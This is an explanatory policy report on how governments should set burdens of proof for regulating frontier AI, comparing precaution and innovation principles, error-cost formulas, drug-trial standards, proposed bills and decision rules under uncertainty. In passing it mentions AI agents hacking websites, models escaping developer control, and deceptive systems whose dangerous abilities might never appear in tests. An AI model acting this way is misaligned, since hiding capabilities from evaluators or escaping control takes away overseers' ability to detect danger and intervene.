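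AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that open models should be permitted by default. Governments would restrict a powerful open model only if the risk was unacceptable and no cheaper measure could reduce it, and their evidence would have to meet a minimum level of confidence. The article accepts that governments might require outside testing before release. It concedes that a developer who discovers a danger after release may be unable to withdraw the model.

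The main difficulty for permissionless innovation is harm that people can't survive or undo. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can take the product back. Thierer allows for this by accepting the strictest controls on harms that are, among other things, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he gives autonomous weapons as an example. Extinction caused by a superintelligence would be irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether it is probable. Thierer's exception covers superintelligence if one of these features is enough, but if a harm must have all of them, the exception covers very little that hasn't already begun to happen.

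Evidence of danger can also arrive late. In August 2025, the AI Frontiers article said that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. By the following May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. A government that required proof of this danger before acting would have had to wait until the model existed.

### Counting both kinds of error

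The weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Both let a government compare the downsides of its options and act before it is certain. Whether it should restrict or permit a product depends on how bad each choice would be if it turned out to be a mistake.

Let F be the harm from permitting a dangerous product and R the benefit lost by restricting a safe one. If p is the chance that the product is dangerous, restricting it is better when

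p × F > (1 − p) × R

or in other words when

p > R/(R + F)

The formula gives a standard of proof for restricting a product. If permitting a dangerous product would be as bad as restricting a safe one, the government should restrict the product only if it is more likely dangerous than safe. If permitting a dangerous product would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of danger is enough.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the government can test it. Dangerous models fail the test 80% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 47%. If it passes, the chance falls to about 2%.

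| Harm of permitting a dangerous model, compared with restricting a safe one | Restrict if the chance of danger is above | Model fails the test | Model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 67% | Permit | Permit |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | Restrict | Permit |
| 100 times as bad | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |

The government should wait for the test result only when a mistaken permission is four times as bad as a mistaken restriction, because only then could the result change the decision. If it is half as bad, the company should go ahead at once, as supporters of the innovation principle would recommend. If it is 100 times as bad, the government should restrict the model at once, as supporters of precaution would recommend. One official could follow both principles without contradiction by applying them to different products.

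The strong forms do conflict. Someone who treats one kind of mistake as infinitely bad sets a threshold of either zero or 100%, and no evidence about the other kind can change their mind.

A better test can make a strict government more permissive. If only 5% of dangerous models could pass, a pass would lower the chance of danger to 0.6%, and the government could permit the model even if a mistaken permission were 100 times as bad as a mistaken ban. But people have to trust the test. Those who think it is worthless will decide based on which mistake they think is worse, so one group will demand a release and another a ban, whatever the result.

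Holding a model back for three months does much less harm than banning it, so weaker evidence can justify the delay. For a program with one use, such as reading X-rays, a regulator can estimate the harm and limit it by starting with a few hospitals. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything that people, including criminals, will do with it.

### What drug trials can teach

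American drug regulators usually want a trial strict enough that a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what this figure should be if regulators based it on the harm of approving a useless drug and the harm of rejecting an effective one. They estimated both from data on how much harm each disease does.

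They found that the test should be looser for deadlier diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients, regulators should accept a trial that a useless drug would pass about a quarter of the time. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, they should be stricter than they are now and accept only a little over a 1% chance that a useless drug would pass.

A simplified example with invented death tolls shows why. Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't. With a 2.5% standard, the trials are large enough to identify 80% of the drugs that work. Loosening the standard to 25% without changing the size of the trials raises that to about 98%. Suppose also that each useless drug regulators approve kills 100 people through side effects before doctors stop using it.

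| | 2.5% standard | 25% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 2.5 | 25 |
| Effective drugs rejected | 20 | 1.7 |
| Deaths if each effective drug would save 50 people | 1,250 | 2,585 |
| Deaths if each effective drug would save 1,000 people | 20,250 | 4,200 |

For the milder disease, the looser standard doubles the number of deaths. For the deadlier one, it cuts them by almost 80%.

This reasoning applies to a narrow program that helps doctors treat a deadly disease, but not to a superintelligence. If it applied to both, the chance of curing aging would justify releasing a superintelligence quickly, on quite weak evidence that it is safe, because aging kills far more people than pancreatic cancer.

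A drug's side effects fall almost entirely on the patients who take it, who hope to benefit and can refuse it. The deaths also stop when doctors stop prescribing it, which limits the harm from approving a bad drug. A superintelligence could kill people who had never used it, and it might be impossible to withdraw. The size of the possible harm can also change which standard is better. In the example of the deadlier disease, where each useless drug kills 100 people, the stricter standard would become the better one if each killed more than about 800.

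Researchers can also measure a drug's harm in a trial, starting with a few dozen volunteers and stopping if they get sick. But a danger that appears only once an AI system is powerful enough to defeat humanity wouldn't show up in a small trial.

### Where actual rules put the burden

Governments and companies have adopted or proposed very different burdens of proof for AI.

| Rule | Who must prove their case | What they must prove | How strongly |
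|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's code of practice | The company | The model's risk is acceptable | To its own satisfaction, though officials can check |
| California's SB 53 | The state, if it seeks a fine | The company broke its duties to assess and report risks | As in other civil cases |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 (proposal) | The company must supply evidence, and an agency must then find a violation | Tests were missing or inadequate, or they found a significant risk | Left open |
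| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 (proposal) | The government | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | To a federal judge, who decides independently |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposal) | Nobody | Nothing, since the ban applies whatever the evidence | Not applicable |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI, 2026 | The states | The company has already broken the law | Usually more likely than not |

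The European code comes closest to the strong precautionary principle. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, companies that sign the code must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market. They may release it only if the risk is acceptable and will stay acceptable. But "acceptable" is a weaker standard than "safe", and the company makes the first judgment. The European Commission can ask to evaluate the model and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

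California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. CMS points out that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and that the largest fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, the largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

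When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This seems to be typical of the laws that pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report covering events through June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he says frontier models should be rigorously tested, as cars, airplanes and drugs are, and that governments should block or reverse releases that fall short. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, replies that plenty of industries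 thrive despite safety regulation. Air travel is a good example, but it doesn't show what engineers might have built without safety rules. Thierer cites a book that blames regulation for holding back advanced aircraft.

### Anthropic's two proposals

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them. A government agency could step in if a developer had not taken these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the tests found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

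Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. Anthropic's framework puts the first burden on the company. If the company failed to supply proper tests, the agency could stop it from releasing more models, even if nobody had shown that those models were dangerous. This is sensible, because the company has the model and its records, and outsiders can't test the model thoroughly without the company's help.

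The framework also lists ways to limit the agency's power, such as requiring it to go to court or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency could not block a model that the company and its evaluator both called safe, even if the agency's own experts disagreed.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, put a much heavier burden on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make this case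 to a federal court.

The two thresholds are fairly consistent, since 50 deaths valued at $10 million each come to $500 million. The word "imminent" could be a bigger problem. A model with a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years would cause an expected 3.4 million American deaths, but a judge might find the danger too remote to count as imminent.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, but would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that anyway, because the government has to prove the danger. But if the law mentions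 only the harm of blocking a model, judges may give that harm more weight than the harm of leaving it available.

The government's case would mostly concern predicted harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says AI agents hacked or probed several websites and platforms in the summer of 2026, but none of the incidents reported by mid-October appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could cite such incidents as evidence of what a model might do next, but they would still have to persuade a judge that something much worse was about to happen.

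They would also depend heavily on the evaluators, whom the companies could choose and pay. The framework suggested that governments might license evaluators and assign highly rated ones to companies at random, but under the draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

### Blocking first and arguing later

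*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft bill. Cimino said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but the bar can't be "so high that the power never gets used". He compared this power to the government's emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals.

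Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He adds that even in workplace cases, officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer first. He wants the government to be able to take a model down at once and argue about it afterward.

The formula for comparing errors supports a lower standard of proof for a short block than for a long one. Suppose a court needs a month to decide. If blocking a safe model for that month would cost its users $500 million, and a dangerous one would do $20 billion of damage in the same time, the government should block the model if the chance of danger is above

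0.5/(0.5 + 20) ≈ 2.4%

To justify a block lasting several years, it would need stronger evidence, unless the harm it prevented also grew with time.

But officials who can block a model on weak evidence can also threaten to block it for other reasons. Or they can be wrong, as they may have been about Fable 5. Anthropic's June framework includes a possible compromise, in which an emergency block would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would let the government act quickly while limiting the harm from a mistaken block.

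The American government has already restricted AI through a less formal process than any of these proposals would require. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos. Nobody had to prove anything, and no court was involved. Anthropic's draft bill would stop other agencies from suspending models, but Cimino says the bill would not replace export controls, which the government used against Fable 5.

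The main alternative in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft required referrals to the Attorney General in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Two of the draft's main sections would have expired after three years. An expiry date partly answers Thierer's complaint about old rules, since Congress would have to revisit the law to keep it, but people would lose the law's protection if Congress did nothing.

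In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

### Bans and lawsuits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 bill that has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence. A company could not get permission by presenting evidence, so anyone who thought superintelligence had become safe would have to persuade Congress to change the law. This makes sense if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test available today could show that such a machine was safe. It is harder to defend if the risk is 5% and researchers are finding better ways to measure it.

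Lawsuits address the question of harm after a product is in use. Several states sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states have to prove their claims, but they can use evidence of what the company said and what happened to its users. People can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. This approach is close to what Thierer recommends, and it suits harms that are documented and limited.

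The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to guard against future harms, but only up to the amount they could pay. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses.

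## How to choose when the probabilities are disputed

A government that compares the two kinds of error still has to decide how likely a product is to be dangerous, and estimates of the risk from AI run from well under 1% to more than 90%.

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Many cases lie in between, such as when someone might be sure that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10% but know nothing more.

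When the probabilities are disputed, a government can maximize expected value, avoid the worst outcome, look for a choice that does tolerably well whatever the probabilities are, or keep its options open while it learns.

### An example: rapid or slow progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast both harms and benefits for rapid and slow AI progress, so we can roughly compare them. The arithmetic here is this report's, not the panel's.

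In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 820 million. Rapid progress would therefore add about 66 million expected deaths (8% × 820 million).

The median forecasts in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* imply that rapid progress would also prevent about 1.1 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050. If it prevented that many every year for 50 years, the total would be 55 million.

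Slow progress is narrowly favored, but small changes to the assumptions can greatly change the result. If the catastrophe killed everyone, rapid progress would add 656 million expected deaths, and slow progress would be favored by about 12 to one. If instead rapid progress raised the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, it would add fewer than 7 million expected deaths and would be favored by about eight to one.

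Counting longer lives can also reverse the answer. Suppose each death takes away 40 years of life. The gap of 11 million deaths then equals 440 million lost years, which rapid progress would offset by giving each of 340 million Americans a little over 15 extra months. The median expert expects a much larger gain, with American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 instead of 85, although most people alive today won't live until then.

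Longer lives could outweigh a risk of extinction if only people alive today count. For example, assume that people have 40 years left on average and that any catastrophe would be immediate. If slow progress gives them a 98% chance of survival, they can expect 39.2 more years (98% × 40). Rapid progress with a 90% chance of survival would match this if it gave every survivor another 3.6 years (90% × 43.6 = 39.2).

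"Rapid" and "slow" describe what AI can do by 2030, and no government can simply pick one, so none of these figures is the effect of a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the panel, it reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. A law that moved ten percentage points of probability from rapid to slow would have a tenth of the effects above, or about 6.6 million fewer expected deaths from catastrophe and 5.5 million more from disease. A different law might make AI safer without slowing it.

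Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three experts give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Expert B | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| Expert C | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 1 point |

The medians match the panel's and are eight points apart, but two of the three experts think rapid progress adds only one point.

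### Maximizing expected value

The calculation above uses expected value, which works best for repeated decisions with known odds. A health service that always funds the treatments with the highest expected benefit will save more lives over the years than one that doesn't. The method also counts a death from malaria and a death in a catastrophe equally, which makes it hard to ignore either.

Its main weakness is that the answer depends on the disputed number. Sometimes a government can avoid this problem by finding the break-even point. Sunstein imagines a technology that would do $500 million of harm and between $600 million and $500 billion of good. Even the smallest benefit in that range exceeds the harm, so a ban would be a mistake. In the example of AI progress, the break-even point is a risk difference of 6.7 percentage points (55 million ÷ 820 million). Anyone sure that the difference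 is larger should prefer slow progress, but credible estimates fall both above and below that figure.

Expected-value reasoning is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, warns that people can defend almost any additional safety spending by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

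### Avoiding the worst outcome

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should choose B.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the worst outcome must be realistic. A slightly better chatbot that might help someone make a deadly virus could meet all these conditions, because its users would lose little by keeping the old one.

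Maximin can't settle the choice between rapid and slow progress, though. A catastrophe is possible either way, so the worst outcomes are equally bad, and the rule doesn't take into account that catastrophe is five times as likely on one path as on the other. Even a complete ban on advanced AI has a terrible worst case, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped or a war over enforcing the ban. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general.

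He is more sympathetic to a narrower version, in which governments take strong precautions against potentially catastrophic harms whose probability nobody can estimate. But he sees serious problems if the precautions would be very costly, create new dangers, or prevent "miracles", meaning enormous benefits whose probability is also unknown.

Slowing all AI progress has the last of these problems, because most people care a lot about 55 million lives and a possible end to aging. The rule fits a ban on superintelligence better if narrower AI could provide most of the same cures, since people would then give up less for safety.

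### Doing tolerably well in every case

Another approach is robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how two researchers used a related method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of both. The researchers built a computer model of the economy and found 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions to represent possible futures. In each scenario they tested, they measured a policy's regret, or how much worse it did than the best policy for that scenario. A policy is robust if its regret stays low across those scenarios.

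The same method works for AI progress. Suppose a government has a third option, rapid progress with safeguards that halve the added risk but reduce the health benefits by a fifth. Both fractions are invented. For each option, the table adds the expected deaths from catastrophe to the disease deaths that the option fails to prevent.

| Expected deaths, in millions | Rapid progress | Slow progress | Rapid progress with safeguards |
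|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress adds 8 points of risk, and a tenth of people die | 66 | 55 | 44 |
| It adds 0.8 points, and a tenth die | 7 | 55 | 14 |
| It adds 8 points, and everyone dies | 656 | 55 | 339 |

If only the first two rows are credible, safeguards are the robust choice, because they are at most about 8 million deaths worse than the best option. If extinction is credible too, slow progress has the lowest regret. It is at most 48 million deaths worse than the best option, while safeguards could be 284 million worse.

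The threshold for "good enough" matters just as much. If the government will accept up to 50 million expected deaths, slow progress fails in every row, but if the limit is 60 million, slow progress is the only option that passes in all three rows.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the worry that this method still relies on unstated probabilities. Someone who leaves out the extinction row is treating its probability as close to zero, and someone who counts the rows an option passes is treating them as equally likely. Critics also ask why anyone should settle for an option that is merely good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad answer partly with an analogy to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A candidate whom nearly everyone finds acceptable can be a better choice than one whom some people love and others can't stand.

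Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for, not as dates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. One reason is that such AGI forecasts have a poor record. Their review cites a study of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

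### Waiting in order to learn

The first three rules treat the decision as final, but a government can also choose a policy that lets it revise the decision later. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be harmful.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster. If so, the disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. When it happens, half of the industries using the technology can't go back to the old one and continue to suffer damage. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

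An industry should adopt the technology only when

gain this year > chance of disaster × yearly arrival rate × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The three starting probabilities multiply to 0.5% (20% × 5% × 50%). An industry should therefore wait if its loss from being stuck would be more than 200 times its gain this year. The least dangerous industries adopt the new technology first, and the rest follow as the chance of disaster falls. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

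If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption.

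The model measures the harm from delay as lost output and is built around a household that lives forever, so it leaves out people who die waiting. A cancer patient with two years to live gains nothing from a technology that arrives in 40 years. Deaths from delay are as irreversible as deaths from a disaster, although survivors can still end a delay that turns out to be a mistake.

How long it is worth waiting depends on how quickly people learn. Suppose the first two rows of the table are equally likely, and research could reveal which is true. Without the research, the best choice is safeguards, with an average of 29 million expected deaths. With the research, the government would choose safeguards in the first case and rapid progress without them in the second, which lowers the average to 25 million. The research would therefore save almost 4 million lives on average. If each year of waiting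 leads to 1.1 million more deaths, the research has to finish within about three and a half years to be worth the delay.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that waiting may teach people nothing about AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives with time even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans thinks people often discover harms only through use, and this can be a reason to adopt faster.

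Suppose a technology would be used for two years, producing benefits worth 1 each year and, if it is harmful, damage worth 4 each year. A government that could not learn whether it was harmful should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But if the first year of full use would reveal any harm, and the government could then withdraw the technology, it should accept a chance of up to 40%. At 40%, the first year has an expected loss of 0.6, which equals the expected gain from a 60% chance of a safe second year.

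Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a government that expects good results should slow down, while one that is somewhat pessimistic may want to try the technology on a small scale. A small trial makes sense for a chatbot in schools, where laboratory tests can't show how students will change their habits, but not for a machine that might kill everyone the first time it fails, because the evidence would come too late to use.

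Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to let industries adopt freely where a disaster would do little harm, and make the most dangerous ones wait until the risk has fallen. This could also produce some of the evidence Gans wants, if the harms in the safer industries resemble those in the dangerous ones.

### Radical optionality

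*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should keep their options open on AI law. Winter and Bullock think there is a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, starting within ten years. Nobody knows what the dangers will be or how to control them, but a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Hiring experts and building secure ways to share information takes years, so they want governments to start this work now and avoid strict rules in the meantime.

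Their list includes company reports to the government, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing, and better security against theft of AI models. They say these would hardly slow companies down. For instance, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

They also favor conditional commitments, which are rules that governments write in advance and that take effect only if a stated event occurs. A law might say that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company must keep it off the market until its safeguards prevent this. The company can plan ahead, and nobody loses anything if the event never happens.

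Choosing the event is difficult. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the world's best systems. Winter and Bullock want agencies to set such definitions because agencies can update them faster than legislatures can.

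Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. But AI companies hold the best data on how much of that research is automated, so a government would need the power to demand the data before it could use the second condition.

Winter and Bullock fear regulating too early because laws are hard to undo. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they point out that nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons.

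Skeptics of government worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures give officials information, not the power to shut companies down, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) argues that people who want much stricter laws should still prefer this plan to the status quo.

A serious objection is that an option to stop is useful only if the government uses it in time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about deceptive systems, the event meant to trigger a rule might never appear in tests.

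Winter and Bullock also rely on expected value more than their emphasis on uncertainty suggests. They say that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation, and that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be well worth its cost. Sarma and colleagues warn about this kind of reasoning, although Winter and Bullock apply it only to public money and not to limits on innovation.

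### Where the rules agree

A government could follow any of the four rules and still want to test frontier models, hire experts, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models. Suppose such a program cost the United States $1 billion a year, the value of 100 lives at $10 million each. By expected value, it would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of an event that kills a tenth of Americans by one in 340,000. The program would also make the worst outcome less likely without giving up any cures, help in nearly every scenario, and provide the information a government needs to change course.

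The rules divide over measures that would delay large benefits.

| | Maximize expected value | Avoid catastrophe | Do tolerably well in every case | Keep options open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, reporting and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holding back a model that fails a serious safety test | If the expected harm exceeds the lost benefits | Yes, unless people lose a lot | Usually | Yes, while engineers try to fix it |
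| Pausing all larger models for years | Depends on the disputed probabilities | Only if the lost benefits are small | Only if extinction is credible | Only if people use the time to learn |
| Banning superintelligence with no end date | Depends on the disputed probabilities | Yes, if narrower AI offers most of the cures | Only if extinction is credible | Only if governments could lift the ban |

The ban is the hardest case for people who want to keep options open, because it preserves the choice to build a superintelligence later only if governments would lift it when the evidence changed. Bostrom doubts that they would.
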